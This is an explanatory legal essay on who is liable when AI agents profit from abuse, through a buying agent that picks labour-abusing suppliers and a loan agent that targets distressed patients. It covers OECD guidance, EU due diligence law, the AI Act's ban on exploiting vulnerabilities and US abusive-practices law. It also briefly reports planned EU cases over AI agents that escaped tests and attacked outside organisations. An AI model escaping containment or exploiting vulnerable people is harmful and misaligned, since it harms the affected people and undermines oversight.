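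According to the OECD, the guidance addresses companies that supply inputs to AI, companies that develop or operate it, and companies in any industry that use it. A data-labelling firm is in the first group, the model company in the second and the retailer in the third. All three should follow the same six steps, but their tasks at each step differ.

Due diligence starts with policy. A company should make senior managers responsible for AI risks, train the staff whose decisions affect those risks, and give those staff incentives compatible with the policy. It should also ask whether its own purchasing practices make it hard for suppliers to behave well. A retailer that bases its purchasing manager's bonus only on the total saved would fail at this step, even before its AI agent placed an order.

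Companies next look for risks. Input suppliers find out what kinds of AI system their customers are building. Developers keep a register of their systems and consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Users list everything they do with AI, and the OECD gives procurement as an example. Companies then examine the most serious risks more closely, judging them by how likely and how severe they are, how many people they affect and whether the harm can be undone. For example, a supplier that withheld wages could repay them, but it could not give back the years a worker spent unable to leave.

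A developer with thousands of customers can't investigate each of them. The guidance suggests screening them with a questionnaire or similar filter, then checking more closely only where there are signs of danger. The developer of the buying agent might ask customers whether they plan to let the agent choose new suppliers without approval.

The third step is to stop or reduce the harm. Developers can test a system, restrict its features, monitor how customers use it, or suspend it. They often keep some leverage even after a sale, because the customer still needs updates and servers. Users can run their own tests and consult the workers the system affects. A buyer can make future orders from a supplier depend on better treatment of workers, and should leave the supplier only as a last resort. The remaining steps are to track whether these measures work, publish the results, and provide or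 support repair of the harm. A company that is only linked to a harm should press the wrongdoer to compensate the victims.

The guidance also recommends concentrating on "control points", companies that many others depend on, and mentions developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on). Checking that such a company does due diligence saves every customer from repeating the work. For the buying agent, though, that check would establish only that the model company had examined its model, and someone would still have to examine the factory.

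OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that campaigned over the guidance, called it disappointing but useful. The network welcomed the emphasis on consulting affected people. Its main complaint was that the guidance doesn't set out the wide range of harms AI can do. It also wanted the guidance to warn clearly about repressive governments as users and to state explicitly where other AI laws fall short on consultation and remedy.

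The complaint about missing harms is partly right here. The OECD's AI guidance illustrates involvement in harm with scenarios about a privacy leak, workplace surveillance and data labelling, but not an agent that makes money from abuse in an unrelated industry. A retailer could give the AI guidance to its technology staff and the ordinary supply-chain guidance to its buyers, and nobody would check how the agent picks factories. The factory workers could not sue over that, since the OECD describes its standards as voluntary, but they could complain to a National Contact Point, a government office that tries to mediate such disputes.

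### The EU directive after the cuts

The broadest binding law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the due diligence directive. *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cut it back before it applied to anyone.

The directive now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, up from the original thresholds of 1,000 employees and €450 million. It covers companies from outside the EU if their EU turnover exceeds €1.5 billion, however few people they employ. Certain franchising and licensing businesses have lower thresholds. National governments have until 26 July 2028 to pass the necessary laws, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029, so the buying agent's workers cannot use the directive in late 2026.

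Suppose it is 2030 and the retailer has 6,000 employees and a turnover of €2 billion. It must first use "reasonably available information" to identify the general areas where abuse is most likely and most severe, and then study those areas in depth. The rights it must consider include a fair wage and freedom from forced labour, such as debt bondage. It must act on harms that it identified or should have identified.

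An AI agent that compares 1,000 suppliers gives the retailer a detailed survey of prices, which greatly increases the information reasonably available to it. The amending directive gives companies some flexibility in judging what is reasonably available, so a retailer could argue that raw price data don't count. That argument would be weak if the retailer's agent had already used the data to choose the factory.

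The European Union's directive also partly addresses the problem of warnings that only software has read. Workers, their unions and charities acting for them can file a complaint with the company. If the complaint is well founded, the law treats the company as having identified the harm, even if no manager saw the complaint. A news story that the agent found by itself would not automatically have this effect, but it could help show what the retailer should have identified.

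The review timetable suits human buyers better than it suits AI agents. Companies must reassess their measures at least every five years, and sooner after a significant change or if they have reason to suspect new risks. An agent could change suppliers every week, or 260 times between scheduled reviews. A retailer could reasonably treat each switch to suppliers in a new region as a significant change, but the text doesn't require it to.

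A company must repair a harm it caused alone or jointly with a partner, but repair is voluntary if only the partner caused it. Regulators can impose fines, and national law must set the maximum at 3% of worldwide turnover, or €60 million for this retailer. When setting a fine, regulators must consider what the company gained from its breach, so the $1.2 million would be relevant. Companies don't have to find every harm, and according to the amending directive, one that took appropriate measures but still missed something should not be penalized.

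The largest loss for victims is the original directive's common rule on civil liability, which defined for every member state when a company had to compensate people for failures of due diligence. The amendment deleted this rule on the ground that national governments should decide such matters. It also removed requirements to let unions and charities sue on victims' behalf and to apply the EU liability rules even where a foreign country's law would normally govern the claim. National law can still provide for all of these.

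Some protections for claimants remain. If a company is liable under national law, victims must be able to get full compensation. They must have at least five years to sue, and a court must be able to order the company to hand over evidence once the victims have made a plausible case. An obvious request would be the agent's records of why it chose the supplier.

Law firms disagree about whether the European Commission still has to review civil liability. The text requires a report by 26 July 2031 on several issues, including "the effectiveness of the enforcement mechanisms put in place at national level" and how well they protect victims. It doesn't mention civil liability by name. The Commission may still examine it, since lawsuits could count as an enforcement mechanism and the list of issues isn't exhaustive, but the wording doesn't clearly require it to.

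The directive covers suppliers much more broadly than customers. A company's "chain of activities" includes the businesses that help make its product or provide its service. It includes businesses on the customer side only if they distribute, transport or store a product on the company's behalf. A large model company would therefore have to consider the people who label its data, but not what a retailer or a lender does with the model. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, had called for the directive to cover these later uses, arguing that technology companies should consider harmful uses before they deal with high-risk clients.

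### France, Germany and the import bans

France's 2017 due diligence law requires companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries, to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious abuses. Victims can sue for harm that a proper plan would have prevented. In June 2025 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld an order requiring the postal company La Poste to improve its plan, which had described the risks too generally.

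The French law covers suppliers with which the company has an "established commercial relationship". That phrase could exclude a factory that an agent uses for one order and then drops. The more often the agent switches, the fewer suppliers the retailer may have to watch, even though frequent switching makes abuse harder to notice.

Germany's supply-chain law has applied since 2023 and now covers companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country. It expressly prohibits withholding an adequate wage. Companies must examine their direct suppliers regularly, but indirect ones only when they have solid indications of abuse. Large companies risk fines of up to 2% of turnover, but victims cannot claim compensation for a breach of the law alone. In September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to abolish the reporting duty and limit fines to serious violations. The amended EU directive lets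 both countries narrow their laws to match it.

Import bans instead target the goods. The EU's ban on products made with forced labour will apply from 14 December 2027 to companies of any size. Authorities will have to establish that forced labour was involved before ordering a product off the market. The United States reverses that burden of proof for China's Xinjiang region. Since June 2022, it has presumed that any goods made there, even in part, involve forced labour unless the importer shows otherwise with "clear and convincing evidence". The same presumption covers goods made by companies on a government list.

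US customs officers can detain goods from the rest of the world under a 1930 law when evidence reasonably indicates forced labour. They used it in 2020 against Top Glove, a Malaysian manufacturer whose migrant workers had gone into debt to pay recruiters. The company paid workers more than $30 million, and customs lifted the ban in September 2021. The workers in the buying agent's case could hardly hope for a better result, and Top Glove's workers got it without having to trace any glove to a particular buyer.

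A ban also gives an optimizer a cost it can calculate. Each of the retailer's four orders contains $2 million of goods and saves $500,000 compared with the old price. If detention meant losing the goods entirely, switching to the cheap supplier would lose money on average once the chance of detention passed 25%. An agent that factored this in might avoid abusive factories, but it might equally learn to prefer those that customs officers didn't know about.

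### Data workers and the price of having no alternative

AI companies also buy the labour of people who label images, rate answers and sort violent text so that models can learn from the results. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (March 2026), by SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinationals, describes this work as essential but largely precarious and invisible. If large customers set the terms, as SOMO argues, they bear more responsibility than the developer of the skin cancer system, because a company that dictates the pay or the pace helps create the bad conditions from the start.

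In 2022 Karen Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández reported in MIT Technology Review that labelling platforms had recruited many workers in Venezuela, where the economy had collapsed but plenty of educated people still had internet access. The platforms gained from the collapse because people accepted work they would once have refused.

A platform can pay less where workers' alternatives pay less, without any information about a country's economy. Suppose a worker can complete 40 tasks an hour, and the platform lowers the price per task until too few people accept. The price stops falling at about 5 cents where workers could earn $2 an hour elsewhere, and at 1.5 cents where they could earn only 60 cents an hour. The loan agent learned whom to approach in the same way.

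The way platforms hand out tasks can reduce pay further. If work appears at unpredictable times and goes to whoever claims it first, people have to wait by their computers without pay. Half an hour of waiting for each paid hour cuts hourly earnings by a third. Workers with another job to go to would log off, so the system again depends on workers having few alternatives. Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, rates platforms out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Its pay standard for online work counts unpaid time, which is easy to miss when a platform quotes only the price of a task.

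Generous payments to a contractor don't necessarily reach its workers. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in January 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay the outsourcing company Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling disturbing text in Kenya, while the labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2. Sama said they earned $1.46 to $3.74 after tax and that the contract price also had to cover its other costs. By either account, a developer that checked only the contract price would have learned little about what the workers earned.

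Kenyan courts have gone further than most in letting such workers sue the customer. Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook posts for the outsourcing company Sama, sued both Sama and Meta in 2022. More than 180 other moderators brought a separate case in 2023 after losing their jobs. Meta argued that it had not employed them and that Kenyan courts had no power over it. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed the cases against Meta to proceed, without deciding whether the claims were true. Doctors later diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the moderators. Moderation is a different job from labelling, but the two can involve similar material, and Sama supplied workers for both.

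The due diligence rules cover data workers unevenly. The UN and OECD standards clearly apply to a developer that buys labelled data. The European Union's directive also covers labelling, and its list of rights includes an adequate living income for the self-employed, which matters because platforms often treat their workers as contractors. But the directive applies only to developers above a certain size, and if the labelling firm alone caused the harm, the developer doesn't have to pay to remedy it. The import bans offer these workers almost no protection, because customs officers can detain physical goods but not labels sent over the internet. Most data work would fall outside the bans anyway, since accepting bad pay for lack of a better option isn't usually forced labour.

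### Paperwork and departure

Critics say that due diligence produces documents instead of better conditions. A clothing factory in Karachi obtained an international certificate for good working conditions weeks before a fire killed more than 250 people there in September 2012. The buying agent's supplier could likewise keep withholding wages after signing a promise to pay its workers in full.

Under the EU directive, a buyer that obtains such a promise must also verify it. If the supplier is a small business, the terms must be fair and the buyer must pay for any independent inspection. A buyer that uses certificates or industry schemes can still be liable under national law. These rules are sensible, but they depend on inspectors finding what a factory wants to hide. The EU also restricts requests for information from partners with fewer than 5,000 employees to cases where a company can't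 reasonably get it elsewhere. That reduces pointless questionnaires, but it may also discourage a few useful ones.

Companies can also avoid the problem by buying elsewhere. A 2010 US law required listed companies to report whether certain minerals in their products came from Congo or its neighbours, and many buyers stopped purchasing there. Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea estimated in 2016 that infant deaths more than doubled in villages near the mines that the policy targeted. The Congolese government had also suspended mining in the area for six months, so the loss of buyers was not the only cause. Even so, the study is strong evidence that a well-meant rule can leave poor people worse off.

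Both the OECD and the EU therefore treat leaving a supplier as a last resort. Under the directive, a covered retailer that can't fix a serious abuse must stop making new deals with the supplier and suspend existing business if the contract allows it. It can stay if leaving would probably do clearly more harm, but it must then keep monitoring the situation. It can also stay while an improvement plan has a reasonable chance of success, and it can't be penalized just for doing so.

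An AI agent makes it very easy for a retailer to drop a supplier. If the retailer simply tells the agent to exclude any supplier with a bad report, the supplier will be gone the same day, but its workers will still be in debt and their employer will have lost a customer. A manager who sees the report first can use the threat of dropping the supplier to get the workers paid.

### Letting AI do the screening

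Companies increasingly use AI to look for abuse as well as low prices. The OECD suggests AI can search supplier records, follow news reports and help verify where goods came from. The EU directive allows companies to use "digital solutions" to identify harms. For a buyer with thousands of suppliers, AI could find cases that no human team would have time to look for.

The law professor Galit Sarfaty warns that it also gives technology firms a new kind of power. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Accountability by Algorithm* (2026), she argues that these firms end up deciding what counts as a human rights risk, how severe it is and which risks come first. She interviewed vendors, consultants and human rights advocates, and studied two providers, Sayari and Assent. She worries that companies come to rely on private models to interpret a legal duty and spend less time talking to the people affected.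 If a vendor gave recruitment debt a low weight, hundreds of companies could stop prioritizing the workers' problem at once.

Screening also works less well when a second system is choosing on price. Suppose 100 of 1,000 suppliers withhold pay, and the screen catches 80% of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of the honest ones. It passes 20 abusive suppliers and 855 honest ones, so only 2.3% of those it approves are abusive. That sounds excellent. But the buying agent is interested in the cheapest suppliers, where abuse is concentrated:

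| | Abusive suppliers that pass | Honest suppliers that pass | Abusive share of those approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 suppliers | 20 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 2.3% |
| The 50 cheapest | 6 of 30 | 19 of 20 | 24% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the 2.3% while the retailer faced a risk ten times as high. The calculation also overstates how well the screen works, because it assumes that abuse is equally easy to detect everywhere. A tool that relies on news reports and complaints will miss more abuse in places without a free press or unions. If the agent treats the absence of bad reports as a sign of safety, it will tend to send orders to those places.

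A retailer can keep screening suppliers, but test the tool on the ones its agent proposes and investigate any approved supplier whose price is unusually low. It should also ask workers what the tool might have missed.

### The checks that the retailer and the model company should have made

For the buying agent, the standards come down to a fairly short list of precautions:

| | Retailer (deployer) | Model company (developer) |
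| --- | --- | --- |
| Before launch | Make a named manager answerable for how the agent chooses suppliers | Test the agent on suppliers that differ only in how they treat workers |
| Setting the goal | Ask for the lowest cost among suppliers that can show they pay in full | Warn customers who set a goal based on price alone |
| Before a large order | Estimate the honest cost, and interview workers privately about pay and recruitment fees | Make the agent seek approval before it moves to a new supplier |
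| While orders continue | Have someone read credible reports of abuse | Make the agent pass on such reports instead of ignoring them |
| If abuse comes to light | Offer $9.20 a unit in return for proof of full pay, and help to get past wages repaid | Look for the same pattern among other customers and correct the default settings |

The model company should make similar checks on the firms that label its data, where it is the buyer.

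The retailer would still have saved money after paying for these precautions. Suppose each cheap supplier has a 60% chance of withholding pay, and a reliable check costs $50,000. The retailer would need 2.5 checks on average to find an honest supplier, at a cost of $125,000. If that supplier charged $9.20, the retailer would save $800,000 on the goods, or $675,000 after paying for the checks.

A shop ordering $100,000 worth of goods could not afford even one such check. The model company could arrange one inspection of a popular factory and share the results with every customer considering buying from it. The company would have to let each customer decide whether to buy, because competition law limits how far rival buyers can agree to avoid a supplier.

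## Laws against exploiting a weakness, whoever created it

Due diligence rules give the lender no duty over the hospital's false bills. Under some other laws, liability depends only on what a company did with a person's weakness, whether that weakness came from a fraud, an illness or bad luck. The lender is then liable as the wrongdoer rather than as someone else's helper, and it is no defence that the lender did not cause the weakness.

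### The European ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to "their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or another. It covers selling and using such a system, so it can apply to both the software company and the lender.

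The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain each condition with examples. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. To apply them to the loan case, suppose it happened in the EU and each patient paid $580 to borrow $2,000 for a year, while similar borrowers paid $400.

A social or economic situation usually means something lasting, such as extreme poverty, but the Commission accepts that a temporary one, such as over-indebtedness, may count. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can experience it. A patient who can't pay the hospital's bill probably qualifies even though she doesn't owe the money, since the collector's demands put her in much the same position as someone who does. A well-off patient who is only frightened probably doesn't qualify, so the same offer could be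 illegal for some of the 5,000 patients and legal for others.

The Commission defines exploitation as "objectively making use" of a vulnerability in a harmful way, regardless of where the vulnerability came from. One of its examples, which is close to the loan agent, is an algorithm that directs advertisements for predatory financial products at people who live in poor postcodes and are in serious financial trouble. But a system that affects poor people more only because of biased training data doesn't automatically exploit them.

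The loan agent falls between these examples because it learned to find people in distress, though nobody designed it to. The guidelines cover targeting people through a closely related characteristic, such as a postcode, and the date of a collector's first call is a better sign of money trouble than a postcode. They also cover a company that knows its system unlawfully discriminates against poor people, knows that serious harm is likely, and does nothing. The lender's position would therefore get worse once someone there compared its loans by date and price.

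The effect is enough, even if the lender didn't intend any of this. The European Commission adds that a system can have an implicit harmful objective that nobody programmed into it. This avoids much of the difficulty courts have when the relevant information was in the software but no person knew it.

Distorting behaviour means leading people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. In the earlier example, 1 person in 10 accepts an expensive loan just after a collector's first call, compared with 1 in 50 normally. The lender could reply that the bill explains the difference, because people who suddenly need money borrow more. It could test this by delaying the offer by a week for a random half of the patients. If 6% of that half accepted, compared with 10% of the others, about 2,000 of the 5,000 borrowers probably took a loan they would have turned down a week later. Some might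 have found a cheaper loan by then, but the timing would still have changed their decision. A regulator wouldn't need the experiment, since it only has to show that such an effect is likely.

The lender's best defence is that the harm was not "significant", a term the Act doesn't define. The Commission tells regulators to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on each individual must be significant, so the $900,000 total isn't enough. An extra $180 would only annoy some patients but would make others miss a rent payment. The Commission gives a similar example that helps the patients, in which insurers charge poorer customers more for the same cover and leave them less able to withstand a shock.

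The greater harm is that a patient borrows $2,000 to pay a bill she doesn't owe. But the guidelines exclude harm from outside factors that a company could not reasonably foresee or control, and the lender had little reason to suspect the hospital. So who caused the patients' weakness doesn't affect whether the lender exploited it, but may affect how much harm the lender is responsible for.

Ordinary advertising is not in itself exploitation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that obeying other laws, such as data protection law, can help a company show that it complies with the Act. Lenders may also take a customer's financial situation into account in a system designed to protect and support vulnerable people, but the loan agent was designed only to raise income.

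The software company also has duties. The European Commission expects developers to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse, exclude prohibited uses in their contracts, and act when they learn of one. An obvious safeguard here would be to limit how much the price can change with the timing of an offer.

If the harm were too small for the AI Act, a regulator could try the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which has no threshold of significant harm. One sign of an aggressive practice under the directive is that a trader exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. But the trader must be aware of the misfortune, so the lender could argue that its software detected the misfortune but none of its staff knew about it.

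### No cases yet

The ban in Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No case under the ban had become public by early December 2026.

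National authorities would normally handle a case like the loan agent's. The Commission's AI Office would handle it instead if the software company had also built the general-purpose model that the agent runs on. Many countries were slow to prepare. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted official contact points for only 8 of the 27 member states in March, and Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) found in April that only Denmark, Finland and Italy had a national AI law in place.

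In May, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) concluded that there was too little experience to judge whether the list of banned practices needed changing. The Commission promised to monitor AI used in debt collection, after some respondents to a consultation asked for stricter rules on that use.

The first formal cases under the Act will probably not be about exploiting a weakness. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the AI Office may open proceedings as early as December over AI agents that escaped from tests and attacked outside organisations. Those cases would rely on the rules for general-purpose models. A patient can complain to a national authority about the loan agent, but the Act itself gives her no right to compensation.

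### "Abusive" practices in American finance

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 bans abusive practices in consumer finance, whatever technology the company uses. Under section 5531(d) of title 12 of the US Code, a company acts abusively if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term of the product. It also does so if it takes "unreasonable advantage" of any of the following:

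- the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions
- her inability to protect her interests in choosing or using it
- her reasonable reliance on the company to act in her interests

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces the ban, interpreted these words in its 2023 *Policy Statement on Abusive Acts or Practices*. It said that taking unreasonable advantage was illegal even if the company had not created the weakness. A third party could have caused the consumer's confusion, as the hospital did here. The bureau also said that it did not have to prove substantial injury and that even a fairly small advantage could be unreasonable, so the lender could not defend itself by arguing that $180 was a modest sum.

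The patients' strongest claim is probably that they were unable to protect their interests. The bureau counted people as unable if they didn't know what steps to take or if those steps were especially onerous. The lender would answer that a dozen competitors offered the ordinary price that afternoon, and that patients in a hurry could still have shopped around. A regulator could reply that the system made its offer at that moment because people then accept offers they would normally refuse. The claim is stronger for a patient who didn't know she could challenge the bill than for one who knew but didn't get round to it.

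A claim based on lack of understanding is harder to make, because the patients understood the loan but misunderstood the bill. However, the bureau interpreted a product's "conditions" broadly enough to include its context. It also thought it reasonable to infer a lack of understanding when people accept material costs for little or no benefit, and a loan to pay a false bill offers no benefit. Reliance would matter only if the lender had presented itself as on the patients' side, for example by offering to help them deal with their medical debts.

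The CFPB suggested judging whether an advantage was unreasonable by asking whether the company would have gained it without the consumer's weakness. It had already taken action against JPay, which charged people leaving prison fees on prepaid cards holding their own money. They had previously received that money free, in cash or by cheque, so the bureau treated the whole fee as an unreasonable advantage. By the same reasoning, the lender's extra $180 was unreasonable, though its ordinary profit might not be, since the bureau accepted that merely serving people without money is not abusive.

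The bureau withdrew the statement in May 2025, along with more than 60 other guidance documents. The statute did not change, and its wording does not require a company to have caused the weakness it exploits. A court could therefore reach the bureau's conclusion without the statement, but the lender could argue that the bureau no longer supports it.

State officials can enforce the federal ban too, which became more important when the bureau dropped many of its cases in 2025. A New York law that took effect in February 2026 also lets the state's attorney general act against abusive practices in business generally. The patients themselves cannot sue under the federal ban.

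### Unfair contracts, emergencies and personal prices

A patient could argue in court that the loan contract is unconscionable, which roughly means too unfair to enforce. The best-known American case is Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture (1965). Ora Lee Williams, who lived on a small government payment, had bought furniture on credit from a shop. The terms let the shop repossess everything she had bought from it if she missed a payment on one item. The court held that a contract can be unconscionable if one side had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other.

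Courts can refuse to uphold a bargain made with someone who had no real choice, whoever took that choice away. In Post v. Jones (1856), a whaling ship had run aground near the Bering Strait, and the crews of three other ships bought its cargo of oil very cheaply. The US Supreme Court refused to uphold the sale because there had been "no market, no money, no competition". The buyers had not caused the wreck, but they still could not keep the bargain. The Court treated them as rescuers and awarded them payment for saving the oil.

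The patients' case is weaker than either of these because they could have borrowed elsewhere, and courts usually require terms much worse than normal. California's Supreme Court held in 2018 that an interest rate can be unconscionable even where no legal limit applies, but the borrowers in that case were paying 90% or more. As a rule of thumb, German courts normally find a consumer loan's price strikingly excessive if its rate is double the market rate or 12 percentage points above it. The patients paid 29% instead of 20%, so the lender could have charged each of them another $60 before reaching either threshold.

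A system that takes a little from many people will often stay within limits like these. Unconscionability is also mainly a reason not to enforce a contract, so it helps someone who has already paid less than someone who hasn't.

Most US states have price-gouging laws, which limit how far sellers can raise prices above their pre-crisis level. These laws usually apply only when officials have declared an emergency, and only to necessities such as food, fuel and medical supplies. California generally bars sellers from raising such prices by more than 10%. A collector's first call may be an emergency for the patient, but officials won't declare one because of it. The laws were written for disasters such as storms, which hit many people at once, whereas an AI system can find 5,000 people who each have a personal crisis on a different day.

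Newer rules deal with prices set for individuals. Since November 2025, New York has required businesses that set such prices to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A retail trade group argued that the requirement violated its members' freedom of speech, but a federal judge dismissed the challenge. The law exempts many financial companies, so it probably wouldn't apply to the lender. Legislators in California, Colorado and other states have proposed restricting the practice itself.

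Under the EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, lenders must tell people when a personalised offer is based on automated processing of their data. A patient would then know that her data had affected the offer, but not that she was paying $180 too much or that she might get a better price by waiting a week.

### Why these laws miss the buying agent

The workers would satisfy the AI Act's condition on vulnerability more easily than the patients. They are deeply in debt, and if they are also migrants, that may count too, because the European Commission lists migration status as a relevant situation. But the workers never deal with the buying agent, so it doesn't distort their behaviour. The Act does cover harm to "another person", but only if the harm comes from distorting a vulnerable person's behaviour.

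The other laws do not help the workers, for similar reasons. The American ban on abusive practices protects consumers of financial products, so it might cover a recruiter's loans but not a retailer's order for goods. The workers could ask a court to set aside unfair terms in their contracts with the supplier or the recruiter, but they have no contract with the retailer. Price-gouging laws protect buyers from high prices, but here the buyer is the retailer, and it is paying a low price.

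All these laws concern how a company treats someone in a weak position. They don't cover the retailer, because it makes its offer to the supplier, which is not in a weak position. They would cover the retailer if it employed the workers directly on the same terms, so they give companies some reason to keep another business between themselves and the people whose weakness lowers their costs.

People who label data for AI companies may be better placed, because a platform often sets their pay directly. Article 5(1)(b) isn't limited to consumers, so it could cover a platform whose software learned to offer lower pay to people with no other income, if the platform and its workers were in the EU and the harm was serious enough. A 2025 Colorado bill would have restricted using personal data to set wages as well as prices, but it didn't pass.

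### The case against

Companies complain that they can't tell in advance what words like "unreasonable" and "significant" prohibit. Between 2020 and 2025, the CFPB issued and withdrew two successive policies on abusive practices under the same statute. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB releases policy statement defining abusive acts or practices* (2023), the 2023 policy appeared to take effect immediately, although the bureau was still inviting comments.

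Even the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group that approved of the statement, asked the bureau to explain further what it means to take unreasonable advantage of someone's inability to protect herself.

The lender has less reason than most to complain that the law is vague. It could stay well within the law by charging the patients what it charges similar borrowers, no matter when it contacts them. An engineer can build that rule into a system without defining "unreasonable".

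A harder problem is that people in trouble may cost more to lend to. *CFPB Goes too Far on Abusive Policy Statement* (2023), by the lenders' trade association AFSA, called the bureau's account of the 2008 financial crisis "revisionist history". It blamed credit-rating agencies and unemployment instead of predatory loans, and pointed out that people who lose their income are more likely to default. Suppose a default costs the lender the full $2,000. If the patients defaulted 9 percentage points more often than other borrowers, the extra cost would be $180 per loan, and the higher price would only compensate for the risk. The loan example rules this out by assuming that similar borrowers pay less, but a regulator would have to check whether they do.

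If the law stops lenders from charging for a real risk, some will stop lending. Illinois capped interest on consumer loans at 36% in 2021. Brandon Bolen, Gregory Elliehausen and Thomas Miller estimated that this reduced the number of loans to borrowers with poor credit by 44%. But losing access to expensive credit does not always harm people. Brian Melzer found in 2011 that households with easier access to payday loans had more difficulty paying their rent, mortgages and utility bills. Neither study tested a ban on exploiting distress, which would still allow ordinary loans at ordinary prices.

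Economists who oppose price-gouging laws argue similarly that high prices attract supplies to a disaster area and discourage hoarding. Rik Chakraborti and Gavin Roberts found that early in the Covid pandemic, online searches for hand sanitiser and toilet paper rose more in states with such laws, which they took as a sign of worse shortages. Searches are only indirect evidence, but the argument is sensible for scarce goods. The argument doesn't help the lender, because loans at the ordinary price were available all afternoon.

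The lender might still respond to these laws by not approaching anyone a collector has recently called. That could hurt a patient with a genuine bill and no other way to pay it. A patient with a false bill would probably be better off without the offer, because she would have more reason to ask the hospital what the bill was for.

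## Dividing compensation among developer, deployer and original wrongdoer

The lender set the price the patients paid and kept the money, so it is fairly clear that the lender should refund the overcharge. The workers' $1.2 million is harder to assign, because up to three companies might owe it. Under most of the tests courts now use, the retailer would be liable only if it had done more than place an order, and the model company is even further removed. If a court held the supplier, the retailer and the model company all liable, it would have to decide how much the workers could collect from each, and who would bear the loss if one of them could not pay.

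### One loss and several defendants

Suppose the court attributes 60% of the fault to the supplier, 30% to the retailer and 10% to the model company. Under several liability, each company owes the workers only its own share of the $1.2 million, so the supplier owes $720,000, the retailer $360,000 and the model company $120,000. Under joint and several liability, the workers can recover the full amount from any one of the companies. A company that pays more than its share can then seek contribution, which means claiming the excess from the others.

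If all three companies can pay, both rules lead to the same division. If the supplier is bankrupt and the workers turn to the retailer, the results differ:

| Rule | Workers receive | Retailer pays | Model company pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several liability | $480,000 | $360,000 | $120,000 |
| Joint and several, retailer absorbs the supplier's share | $1.2 million | $1.08 million | $120,000 |
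| Joint and several, solvent companies split the supplier's share | $1.2 million | $900,000 | $300,000 |

The main argument for joint and several liability is that somebody has to bear the supplier's missing $720,000, and the workers did nothing wrong. The main argument against it is that a company can end up paying far more than its share of the fault. If the retailer went bankrupt too, the model company would owe $1.2 million even though it was only 10% at fault.

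American states have compromised in different ways. Some apply joint and several liability only to defendants with more than a set share of the fault, often 50%. That rule wouldn't help these workers, because the only company above 50% can't pay. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as lost pay, but not to pain and suffering. English law lets victims recover their full damages from any liable party, and a 1978 statute then lets the judge divide that amount among the defendants in whatever way is just and equitable.

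A company that knowingly helped a wrongdoer is usually liable for the whole loss, even in many states that otherwise divide it. Linda Hamilton, who kept the burglar's accounts, was liable for the entire judgment of about $5.7 million over a killing she didn't know about. So if the workers win by showing that the retailer joined in the abuse, the percentages may affect only how much each company pays the others, not how much the workers can collect from the retailer.

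The retailer might not be able to recover anything from the others, though. The US trafficking statute doesn't mention contribution, and in 1981 the Supreme Court refused to create a right to contribution in antitrust cases because Congress hadn't provided one. If courts took the same view of trafficking claims, the workers' choice of whom to sue would determine who paid.

A legislature can also make the buyer guarantee the wages. Under a California law in force since 2022, clothing brands are jointly and severally liable for unpaid wages owed by contractors that make their clothes in the state. The workers don't have to show that the brand knew about the underpayment or was careless. If the buying agent's supplier were a garment factory in Los Angeles, its workers could probably claim their unpaid wages from the retailer.

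### Original wrongdoers who are abroad or immune

Workers may be unable to collect from a supplier abroad, even if it has plenty of money. A court in the retailer's country may have no power over the supplier, and a court in the supplier's country may not enforce a foreign judgment. The retailer would face the same obstacles if it paid the workers and then claimed $720,000 from the supplier. But it might owe the supplier for goods already delivered, and if the contract allowed, it could deduct the $720,000 from that payment. The workers can't do this, which is a practical reason to make the retailer bear the risk that the supplier doesn't pay.

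The original wrongdoer may also be immune from suit. A government that owns the factory might be immune, although many countries allow suits over a foreign state's commercial activities. A public hospital in the United States may have immunity under state law. Some states, including Colorado, let a jury assign part of the fault to someone the victim can't sue. Under several liability, the victim then can't recover that part of the compensation. The lender would therefore have a reason to ask the jury to assign as much fault as possible to an immune hospital.

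That tactic should fail for the extra $900,000, which the lender alone decided to add, because courts try to separate losses by cause before they divide any by fault. If the 5,000 patients each borrowed $2,000 to pay false bills, the hospital wrongly collected $10 million. The patients could reasonably claim the $2 million in ordinary loan charges, or $400 each, from the hospital too, because those charges followed from its bills.

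### When somebody else's act comes in between

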